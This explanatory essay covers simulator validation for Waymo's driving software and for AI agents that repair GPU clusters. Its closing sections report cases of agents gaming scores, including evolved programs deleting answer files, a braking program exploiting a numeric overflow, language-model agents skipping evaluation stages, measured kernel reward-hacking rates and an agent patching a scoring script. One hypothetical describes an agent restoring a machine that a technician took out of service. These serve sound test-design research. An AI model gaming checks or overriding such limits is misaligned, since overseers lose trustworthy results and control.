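In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues took their test situations directly from records of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They reconstructed how the vehicles had been moving before each crash, then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and simulated the outcome. The 72 crashes provided 91 roles to test. The original driver had started the conflict with an unexpected manoeuvre in 52 of these roles and had been responding to someone else in the other 39.

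Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the driver who was responding, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the car from behind, much as in the original crash.

The perfect result for the first group is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a driver who ran a red light also removes the decision to run it. Human crash records reflect human mistakes, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that these crashes may not represent the ones a widely deployed automated system would have. Each simulation also produced only one outcome, so the results do not account for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software's behaviour.

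An attentive human driver is a better comparison. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software and the NIEON model of such a driver in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

The obvious objection to all of these tests is that Waymo built the driving system, the simulator and the model of the human driver, chose the scenarios and set the pass mark. This could bias the results even if nobody cheats. The human model calculates its response time from how the danger develops, not from camera or laser data, so if the simulated sensor data were too clean, only Waymo's software would benefit. That is a particular concern for the reconstructed crashes, which used artificial sensor data. In the track experiment with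 a small-scale car, clean depth data hid this kind of failure.

An outside laboratory could answer much of the objection by choosing its own scenarios and running them in Waymo's simulator and on a track. In any case, Waymo doesn't rely on simulation alone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor driving provides enough information by itself to decide whether a car is ready.

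### The road record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

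The human figures come from police reports and mileage data, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The injury figure is also corrected for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found a smaller but still large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

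The pattern of crashes on the road also fits the reconstructions. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48% below it. Being hit from behind was the one problem that Waymo's software couldn't solve in simulation. This supports the simulator only mildly, because any careful driver would struggle to avoid being hit from behind.

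The road record is good evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets. It can't validate the 13,000 simulated scenarios in the way a paired test would, because the scenarios don't predict a crash rate without data on how often each one occurs. The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, notes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the technology may have changed since the cars drove many of those miles.

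### Driving into closed lanes

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides because its cars had been entering construction zones. In June, the company filed a recall report that described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides starting in late July.

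The changes didn't fully work. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. To return to California's freeways, it has to show the regulator that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

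The published evidence does not show whether Waymo's simulator covered such closures, or how the corrected software did in simulation before the rides resumed. The tests that Kusano and colleagues describe would not have settled the matter, because their library for San Francisco and Phoenix left out freeways and covered surprising moves by other road users, not closures marked with cones. The road record would not have revealed the problem either, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways and a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anything does not add to the crash count.

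Tests of cluster agents could easily have the same blind spot. Suppose a technician has taken a machine out of service to replace a part, and an agent looking for spare capacity puts it back into service. If the score counts only the jobs the agent gets running again, this dangerous action might raise it. The library needs incidents where the right response is to leave something alone, and the scoring has to penalise forbidden actions even when they do no visible damage.

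### When practitioners trust a simulator

Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners in six countries, who trusted simulators for some purposes and not for others. A simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route or steers might be useless for testing how it perceives its surroundings. Shadows, reflections and sensor quirks are hard to reproduce, and an error in perception can cause errors in everything the car does next. The practitioners still wanted physical tests for hardware faults and communication delays.

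One of them described how a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer. Earlier simulation results may then no longer apply, even if the simulated world was accurate.

The practitioners expand their libraries with road data and AI-generated scenarios, though one warned that generated emergencies can become unrealistic. None described an established way to tell when a library covers enough. They decide when to stop testing using a mixture of coverage measures, mileage targets, fixed requirements and experience, and sometimes the schedule limits how much they can test. These are nine people's accounts of their own work, and the researchers found seven of them through existing contacts. Still, their lack of a better answer on coverage is notable, given that they had up to 12 years in the field.

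### What regulators require

Regulators look for evidence beyond a simulator's realistic appearance. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, recommends a multi-pillar approach that combines virtual tests, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes, and monitoring of cars already in service. A catalogue of scenarios guides the testing. One kind of evidence may expose a weakness in another. For example, monitoring in service can reveal a problem such as the freeway closures even if every earlier test missed it.

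Manufacturers that want to use simulated results also need a credibility assessment of the simulator. The UNECE guidelines cover what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and code are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended test. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a similar assessment. The manufacturer must describe the simulator's purpose and known limitations, validate it against physical tests, and estimate the uncertainty in its results. More uncertainty calls for a larger safety margin. If the simulated stopping position can be off by a metre, a car that stops 60 centimetres short of a pedestrian in simulation hasn't clearly passed.

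A cluster team could write a similar statement for its own simulator. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Driving simulator | Simulated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | test braking when another car cuts in | compare agents on network faults |
| Validation | the same cut-ins on a track | the same faults injected into real machines |
| Error bound | stopping position within 1 m | success rate within 10 points |
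| Limits of use | dry motorways, up to 110 km/h | up to 256 GPUs, no storage faults |

The limits of use are probably the most valuable line in the statement for a cluster. Without them, a team that has validated its simulator only on network faults might cite its scores as evidence that an agent can handle any fault. The statement also needs an expiry condition, since new GPUs or a new version of the communication software could make the validation out of date.

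### A library of cluster incidents

Incident reports are the natural place to start a cluster library, as crash reports were for cars. To weight the incidents, the team would need to know how often each fault occurs, for instance per million GPU-hours. A 10,000-GPU job that runs for 30 days uses 7.2 million GPU-hours, so it would hit a fault that occurs once per million GPU-hours about seven times. A 100-GPU test cluster would have only a 7% chance of hitting it in the same month. A company that builds its library on a small cluster could therefore miss faults that its largest jobs hit every week. Scaling up the small cluster's fault counts isn't always enough, because some problems, such as stragglers, depend on how many machines have to work together.

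The library should keep one version in which incidents occur at realistic frequencies and another in which rare incidents occur more often. The realistic version is for estimating how often an agent will succeed in production. The other is better for finding weaknesses, but its raw score would make the agent look worse than it is, much as evenly spaced gaps made the car look worse in the cut-in example.

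*Combined faults* are too numerous to test them all on real machines. Fifty single faults make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Frequencies can help narrow the list, but multiplying the frequencies of two faults gives the frequency of the pair only if the faults are independent. Two independent faults that are each present 1% of the time would occur together 0.01% of the time. If a cooling failure causes both, they could occur together a hundred times as often. Incident reports therefore need to record every fault present, including those that engineers found only after fixing the first.

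Near-misses are harder to collect because often nothing breaks. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a method that cluster teams could copy. When a test driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not. They start from the car's recorded position and speed and use the software version it was running at the time. If the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, they may have to simulate that person's reaction too, since a real pedestrian might have stepped back.

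When an engineer blocks an agent's command on a cluster, the engineer could save the state of the system and run the command on a simulated copy. The copy would have to reproduce how other software reacts, such as a scheduler that moves jobs away from a restarted machine. Records of blocked commands would capture mistakes that only agents make, which reports of incidents handled by humans can't contain.

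A team can estimate how many incidents its scenario library is missing. One way, modelled on Waymo's check of 419 events, is to set aside the latest incidents and count how many have no equivalent in the library. Another is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method. It divides the number of incident types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents to get the approximate chance that the next incident will be of a new type. If a team has recorded 400 incidents and 60 types have occurred only once, the chance is about 15%.

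Both methods assume that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones and that somebody will notice and report them. The first assumption fails when a cluster moves to new hardware, much as San Francisco's crowds differed from anything in suburban Phoenix. The second fails when a GPU occasionally returns wrong numbers without an error, or when an engineer restarts a hung job without filing a report, because those incidents are never counted. A team could find some of these cases by rerunning a random sample of apparently healthy jobs and comparing the results, and by searching the scheduler's logs for restarts with no matching report.

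## Training across randomized simulators

A scenario library varies the situations a system has to handle. Developers can also vary the simulator itself while a policy trains in it, a method known as domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that if the simulator varies enough, the real world will look to the policy like one more variation. Jakobi used the same principle for his T-junction, but he randomized the robot's sensor readings. Most modern versions change the simulator's settings instead.

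### The method

1. Choose which settings of the simulator to vary, such as friction or lighting.
2. Give each setting a range.
3. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), draw a value for every setting and build a simulator with those values.
4. Run the policy in that simulator and add up its rewards.
5. Adjust the policy to raise its average total, and go back to step 3.

In symbols, training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that maximize

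$$J(\theta)=E_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[E_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\theta,\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is the list of settings, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution they are drawn from, $\tau$ is one episode of $T$ steps, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The factor $\gamma \le 1$ can give later rewards less weight. Ordinary training fixes $\xi$ and takes only the inner average.

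Suppose one policy scores 100 in simulator A but 20 in simulators B and C, while another scores 80 in all three. Training in A alone favours the first policy, but training across all three favours the second because its average score is higher (80 against 47).

Muratore and colleagues advise starting with the few settings that matter most, because the computation needed to estimate the outer average grows exponentially with the number of settings. Most researchers redraw the settings once per episode. Redrawing them at every step can produce physically impossible states. For example, if the cubes in a stack changed size while their positions stayed fixed, they would overlap or float apart.

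Randomization affects a policy differently depending on whether the randomized setting should influence its actions. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the simpler case, in which an image depends on something relevant, such as an object's position, and something irrelevant, such as its texture. If the right answer doesn't depend on texture, training on random textures tends to make the network ignore it. Friction does affect the right action, because a robot has to push harder when there is more of it. The policy then needs either an action that works across the whole range or a way to infer the friction from what has happened so far.

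### From coloured blocks to a robot hand

Tobin and colleagues trained networks to locate simple objects, such as cones and cubes, in images from an ordinary camera. The simulated scenes looked unrealistic, with random lights, camera positions and clutter, and a random colour, gradient or checker pattern on every surface. On 480 real photographs, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3–0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

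Some kinds of variety mattered more than others. When Tobin and colleagues left clutter out of the training scenes, error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 settings, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the puck's friction and the delay between actions. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm.

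| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The fairest test of randomization compares the two policies without memory. The one trained without randomization succeeded in 0% of real trials, and the one trained with it succeeded in 67%. Memory probably helped too, since it lets a policy work out how the puck is responding, but with so few trials the difference between 70% and 89% could be chance.

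Peng and colleagues then retrained the best policy, each time with one setting no longer randomized. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 29% with a fixed delay between actions, 25% without sensor noise, 48% with fixed puck friction and 64% with fixed arm masses. Delays and sensor noise mattered at least as much as friction and mass, so delays and imperfect readings are worth considering when choosing what to randomize in a simulated cluster.

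Choosing 95 ranges by hand is laborious. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated the choice of ranges. Their algorithm starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. From time to time, it sets one parameter to the end of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the average score is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the score is below a lower one. The simulators become more varied as the policy improves.

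The hand solved a Rubik's cube, but the team measured the effect of randomization on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. The score is the average number of targets reached in a row, up to 50, across 500 simulated and 10 real trials.

| Ranges | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

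The effect was even clearer in the hand's vision network, which estimated the cube's orientation. Training with randomization increased the network's error in simulation from 4 to 6.5 degrees but reduced its error in reality from 129 to 7.8 degrees.

### Calibration and real data

Aljalbout and colleagues describe domain randomization as one of the most popular ways to cross the reality gap, and say it helped four-legged robots walk and drones race at champion level. They still recommend making the simulator as accurate as possible, and using methods such as randomization only for the gap that remains. The next steps are to test on the real system, adjust the simulator and retrain.

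Calibration means adjusting the simulator's settings until its output matches measurements. This avoids wasting training on impossible conditions, but it can give a false sense of precision. For example, a block may be hard to push because it is heavy or because the table is rough, and the measurements may not distinguish the two. One solution is to randomize among all the combinations of settings that fit the measurements. In a three-fingered positioning task that Muratore and colleagues review, a policy trained in one carefully calibrated simulator worked on the real robot, but policies trained across several simulators tolerated modelling errors better.

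Calibration also can't fix a simulator whose equations are wrong, such as one that treats flexible parts as rigid. In that case, engineers can train a model to predict the difference between simulated and real behaviour, and add the predicted difference to the simulator's output.

Developers can also train the policy on a mixture of simulated and real data. Aljalbout and colleagues report that this has helped camera-guided robot arms and large general-purpose robot models. Real examples can contain effects that nobody thought to simulate, but someone has to collect them. For a cluster, the real examples would mostly be recordings of past incidents, which don't change in response to an agent's repairs. Some network researchers avoid that limitation by training on data from policies in live use.

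A cluster team could reasonably measure how long restarts take and how far clocks drift, randomize whatever it can't measure well, and keep real incidents for the faults its simulator reproduces badly.

### What randomization costs

A policy that has to work in every simulator may be too cautious for the real cluster. Suppose a training job stops reporting progress and is equally likely to have hung or to be in a harmless pause. Restarting a healthy job loses 20 minutes of work, while any time spent waiting on a hung job is wasted. On the real cluster, harmless pauses last anywhere up to 2 minutes, so the best policy is to wait 2 minutes and then restart. If the simulators include pauses of up to 15 minutes, with all lengths equally likely, the best policy is to wait 15 minutes. An agent that learned this policy would waste an extra 13 minutes on every hang on the real cluster, or about 217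 GPU-hours for a job on 1,000 GPUs. An agent that could look up how long earlier pauses had lasted might avoid much of this waste.

Randomization ranges that are too wide can also slow or even prevent learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges, policies with wider ranges took longer to learn, and the team suspects that a hard enough task would become impossible. Their cube-solving policy used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Cluster agents will get far less. If each practice incident takes ten minutes, 10,000 of them would occupy one simulated cluster for 69 days.

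Manually chosen ranges also go out of date. An earlier OpenAI policy averaged 18.8 successes at the block task on the real robot hand. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy again, after changes to the hand and its surroundings, it averaged 4.0. Setting ranges automatically reduces the manual work, but the ranges expand according to what the policy can handle, which may not match real conditions. People also still have to choose which settings to vary.

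Most methods also draw each setting independently, although real conditions often occur together. On a cluster, a congested network might both slow a job down and delay the metrics that would explain the slowdown. If a simulator drew these two effects independently, an agent would see them together far less often in training than in production.

The most serious limit of randomization is that it can't vary something the simulator doesn't contain. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature among the effects that robot simulators often omit. If a simulated cluster doesn't model heat, randomizing its parameters won't produce a GPU that fails only when hot.

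General disturbances can cover some of what a simulator leaves out. Akkaya and colleagues used randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulated hand, hoping to stand in for physical effects they hadn't modelled. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of crisps under the real puck, and the policy still succeeded 91% of the time. But the packet mainly changed how the puck slid, and the policy had trained on a wide range of friction, so the result gives little reason to expect robustness to a completely different kind of fault.

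### Randomized search results for a language-model agent

In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomization to an agent that answers questions by finding and watching online videos. A live video search took about 13 seconds and failed more than a quarter of the time, so they built a local search engine over 43,751 videos that returned results in under 0.4 seconds. But the right video could keep appearing near the top of the local results, and an agent might learn to trust the first result without checking it.

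They therefore randomly chose how much to alter the results of each search. They left the results unchanged in 55% of searches, with the right video at the top, and altered them moderately in 35% and severely in 10%. In the severe cases, the right video stayed at the top only 25% of the time and disappeared 12% of the time. These searches also showed four to eight misleading videos and often garbled titles, and 3% of them returned nothing. Over all searches, the right video stayed at the top about 75% of the time and disappeared about 2% of the time, so the agent met difficult searches regularly without losing most of its chances to learn.

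To test the method, Zhou and colleagues trained one agent with fixed search results and another with randomized ones, and measured both agents' accuracy on the live web at intervals during training. Both improved in the simulator. On the live web, accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points per ten training steps with fixed results and by 0.39 with randomized ones.

That is an eightfold difference in the trend but a small difference in accuracy. Over the 70 steps of the comparison, the advantage was 2.4 points, or about one and a half tasks on a test of only 63. The result agrees with the robot studies but would be weak evidence without them.

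The main result also doesn't show whether randomization helped. On the full set of 210 tasks, the agent's accuracy was 30.0% before training, 36.7% after it learned from another model's examples, and 40.5% after it practiced with randomized search. The last step gained eight tasks, but there was no comparison agent trained on fixed search results, so some or all of that gain could have come from practice alone.

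The agent had mostly learned to recover from failed searches before the randomized practice, which might be expected to teach that skill. After an empty result, it tried a substantially different query 92% of the time before the practice and 87% of the time afterwards. The share of tasks on which it reached the 50-turn limit changed more clearly, falling from 15.7% to 2.9%, though again practice with fixed results might have had the same effect.

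### Randomizing a simulated cluster

A simulated cluster offers an agent similar shortcuts. Each setting in this table would make one of them less reliable.

| Setting | What to vary | Shortcut it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | number of machines, their network links, placement of the job | memorizing which machine tends to fail |
| Log format | wording, field order, units, machine names | searching for one exact phrase |
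| Clock skew | error of each machine's clock | blaming the machine with the earliest error |
| Missing metrics | which readings are absent or late | treating a missing reading as proof of a fault |
| Background noise | other jobs, harmless warnings, brief slowdowns | blaming the only warning in the logs |
| Fault timing | when the fault starts, how long it lasts | reading only the last few lines |

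How well a shortcut works can depend on the clock skew in the simulator. Suppose a faulty machine stops 200 milliseconds before its neighbour. With perfect clocks, an agent can always identify the faulty machine by picking the earlier timestamp. If each clock has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the timestamps will be in the wrong order 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 500 milliseconds, this rises to 39%, and the agent will need other evidence, such as which machine was waiting for the other.

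The environment should randomize the topology, log format and clock errors once per episode, then apply them consistently. If a machine's clock runs 300 milliseconds fast, all its logs should show the same offset. A new topology also has to change which ranks wait for one another, or the evidence will contradict itself, much as the resized cubes would overlap. Missing readings and background warnings can come and go during the episode.

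Some randomized simulations will remove the only evidence that identifies the faulty machine. Rewarding the agent for naming that machine would then teach it to guess. The scoring should instead accept a safe response to uncertainty, such as removing the whole group of suspect machines, as ByteDance's repair system does.

Training could begin on a simulated cluster calibrated to the team's own, then widen the range of one setting at a time as the agent improves. Where production records exist, the team could copy whole combinations of conditions from them to preserve links such as the one between congestion and late metrics.

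### Randomization as a test

Testers can also use randomized clusters to examine an agent that has never trained on one. They run the agent on the same incidents in several variants of the cluster and compare its scores. If it solves 84 of 100 incidents with the usual log wording and 61 when the logs are reworded, it probably depends on the wording, which may be a simulator artifact.

Some of the spread in scores across variants will be due to chance. Even if the variants made no difference, an agent that solves 80% of incidents on average would have scores with a standard deviation of 4 points if each variant used 100 different incidents. If the observed standard deviation is 10 points, the variants contribute a standard deviation of about 9 points, because the variances add and $\sqrt{10^2-4^2}\approx 9.2$.

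A drop in score is easiest to interpret when the change to the simulator, such as rewording a log, doesn't alter the evidence or the correct repair. Removing metrics makes the incident harder for anyone to diagnose, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was relying on a simulator artifact. Agents trained on randomized logs also need to be tested on formats they haven't seen, or the test may only measure how well they remember the training set.

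A steady score across variants doesn't show how often the agent will succeed on a real cluster. The robot hand policy trained with manually set randomization ranges averaged 42.5 out of 50 over 500 randomized simulations, with a standard error of only 0.7, but it averaged 2.7 on the real hand. It outscored the comparable policy with automatic ranges in simulation, yet that policy scored five times as high on the real hand. The simulated test probably favored the manual policy because it used nearly the same ranges that policy had trained on. The five policies with automatic ranges ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real hand.

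Randomized variants can also share the same unrealistic feature. If every simulated incident has exactly one fault, an agent that stops looking after the first fault will score equally well across topologies, log formats and clock skews, but it will fail whenever a real cluster has two faults at once. Paired tests on real machines could reveal this failure, provided they included incidents with multiple faults.

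## Cases of agents exploiting flaws in a simulator

Randomizing a simulator helps little if every version has the same flaw, and optimizing for high scores can expose a flaw long before the developers notice it. Researchers have published dozens of such cases, from evolved creatures to language-model agents. They have also begun to measure how often agents take shortcuts, but mostly on AI research tasks rather than cluster repair.

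### Free energy and box surfing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks to swim in simulated water. His simulator used Euler's method, which moves time forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but fast motion caused larger errors. Some creatures twitched small body parts quickly, gained energy from the errors, and swam at unrealistic speeds.

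A weight on a frictionless spring is much simpler than Sims's creatures, but it shows where the energy comes from. If the weight has position $x$ and velocity $v$ and swings at angular frequency $\omega$, one Euler step of length $h$ gives

$$x'=x+hv,\qquad v'=v-h\omega^2x.$$

The energy is proportional to $v^2+\omega^2x^2$, and after one step it becomes

$$v'^2+\omega^2x'^2=(1+h^2\omega^2)\,(v^2+\omega^2x^2).$$

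A real spring of this kind would keep the same energy forever, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a spring swinging at 1 radian per second gains about 1% more energy in a second. At 20 radians per second, or about three swings a second, its energy grows fifty-fold in the same time.

In another case, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robot extra energy, and it vibrated quickly across the ground. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks at most 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step, but up to 2 centimetres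 in a 20-millisecond step. If the upward push works like a spring, its energy is proportional to the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply 400 times as much.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect solutions. These solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to landings that would have destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

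In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, competition led agents to exploit flaws in the simulator. Two teams of simulated agents played in an arena with movable boxes and ramps, and their reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers climbed onto a box, gripped it and rode it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they were not on the floor. Some hiders also used a flaw in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena.

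### What a collection of cases can show

One well-documented case proves that an exploit is possible, but even a hundred wouldn't show how common exploits are, because nobody has counted the experiments in which nothing strange happened. Lehman and colleagues also picked their 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the cases were chosen for being unusual.

A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, adds 26 cases from machine learning. It mostly leaves out staged tests of bad behaviour and concentrates on surprises that came up while researchers were studying something else. The cases are therefore more natural, but they still aren't a representative sample.

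The published cases may also understate how common exploits are. Researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and never write about it, and exploits that nobody notices can't appear in the collections. For people testing agents on simulated clusters, the collections are most useful as a list of things to check.

Some of the cases result from a poorly chosen reward, not a flawed simulator. An agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The game worked as its designers intended, but its points were a poor measure of racing. Likewise, an agent rewarded for every alarm it clears might learn to set off alarms, and a more accurate simulated cluster wouldn't prevent that.

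### Four causes

Exploits of the simulator or the test itself mostly have one of four causes. The cluster examples in this table are invented illustrations.

| Cause | Reported case | What it might look like on a simulated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics | robots that sank into the ground and bounced | waiting processes continue when another one dies |
| Omitted cost | programs that slept to avoid a limit on computation | a restart takes no time |
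| Clue to the answer in the data | food and poison that always alternated | the fault-injection tool writes its name in a log |
| Access to the scoring | a program that deleted the answer files | the agent can edit the file that records the job's progress |

*Wrong physics* in a simulated cluster means wrong rules about how its parts affect one another. Suppose a mock replaces collective operations with a barrier that waits only for live ranks. If one rank stalls, the agent can kill it and the others will carry on, so the job appears to recover. On a real cluster, the others would still need the dead rank's data, and the job would hang or crash.

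If a simulator doesn't count all the time and resources an action uses, wasteful actions can score well. The sleeping programs came from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its developers had limited how much processor time a program could use, and a sleeping program uses none. Suppose that on a real cluster, a restart loses 10 minutes and an unattended hang loses 60. Restarting after an alarm saves time on average only if the chance of a real hang is above one in six. If the simulator counts no lost time for restarts, the best policy in the simulator is to restart at every alarm. When only 5% of alarms are real, that policy loses 10 minutes per alarm on the real cluster, while ignoring every alarm would lose an average of 3.

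Existing simulators leave out many factors that affect performance, often deliberately. In *SIRIS* (2026), Hwang, Cho and colleagues list omissions that developers have documented, such as network congestion in one of ASTRA-sim 2.0's models and runtime overhead in FlexFlow. It is hard to tell when an omission changes which option is best.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when a simulator is flawed. They made small changes to a simulator of a system that serves language models, then asked 13 models to choose the best of four designs for a given workload. The right design still ranked first in the altered simulator in half of the 58 problems, so a model that always followed the simulator would score 50%. GPT-6 Sol scored 66% and Grok 4.7 scored 67%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as well as they had with the unaltered simulator, where their scores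 were nearly perfect. Some models identified the flaw and still chose the wrong design. The study took its right answers from the unaltered simulator, not from real machines, but the results suggest that the best models could help check a simulated cluster for important omissions.

*Clues in the data* let an agent find the answer without doing the task. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, simulated creatures had to learn which objects were safe to eat. The researchers always alternated food and poison, so the creatures evolved to eat every other object without learning which were safe. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

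Fault injection easily leaves clues of this kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into systems of cooperating AI agents and asked language models to diagnose them from telemetry. They first removed the injection markers and fault labels from each trace, and hid its directory path because the folders were named after the faults. Even the most capable model they tested named the right fault only 24.8% of the time, so there was probably no easy clue left. However, every injected delay lasted about 15 seconds. That doesn't matter for models that haven't seen the data before, but an agent trained on such traces could learn to look for 15-second delays.

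A tester can check for leftover clues by asking an agent to name the fault from logs that end before the fault took effect. If there are ten equally common faults and no early symptoms, the agent should be right about 10% of the time. A much higher score would mean the logs contain such clues.

An agent with *access to the scoring* can get a high score without doing the task. GenProg's developers once scored programs by comparing their output with answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring then gave it and every other program a perfect score.

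Language models that write algorithms have exploited similar flaws. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-driven systems research, in which models propose algorithms, a program scores them, usually in a simulator, and the models improve on the best ones. When the researchers used this method to evolve code that detects failures in teams of AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and scored highly without doing the whole task. The researchers list such gaming as one of nine common ways the method fails. They recommend scoring correctness, efficiency and robustness together and adding tests to catch cheating.

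Putting the scoring out of the agent's reach is safer still. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests whether a language model can improve the software around another agent, a task that requires it to read past answers and scores. The model can change only its own workspace and the software it is improving. The scoring programs run outside the model's sandbox, and the agent under test never sees the answers. On a simulated cluster, the program that decides whether a job has recovered should run on a machine the repair agent can't log into, and should not rely on files the agent can edit.

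### How often agents take shortcuts

Some recent studies do report the total number of cases examined, so a rate can be calculated. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent's code and keeps the changes that raise its score on hidden data. The researchers had three versions of the agent speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. This task had not been used to select the agents.

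The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs for GPT-2 and two kinds of image model. They counted a result as reward hacking (a higher score without the intended improvement) if a kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but either crashed or lost over half of its speedup in training.

| Agent | Reward hacking | Kernel and training-program pairs, out of 38 |
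|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Middle of the run | 39% | 15 |
| End of the run | 32% | 12 |
| Agent built by people | 39% | 15 |

All four agents used the same language model, so the differences come from the surrounding code or from chance. The fall from 21 pairs to 12 is probably real, but the three-pair difference between the last agent and the human-built one could easily be chance. The study doesn't identify which of the rewrites reduced the rate.

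The term "reward hacking" may also overstate what the study measured. A kernel could lose its speedup because the training program uses it under different conditions, even if the agent did not cheat. The figures are better read as how often an improvement in a small, artificial test failed to carry over to real training, which may be more useful to someone building a simulated cluster.

The last agent in the line also patched one task's scoring script, which had been failing every test case whenever one crashed. The patch fixed a real bug, but an agent that can fix a scoring script could also rewrite it in its own favour.

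*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured shortcut-taking more directly. It gave seven AI agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, the training data and the public test contained records from the same sources, such as devices. An agent could look up a device's past values instead of learning how its measurements relate to the answer. The hidden test used new devices, so an agent could not look them up.

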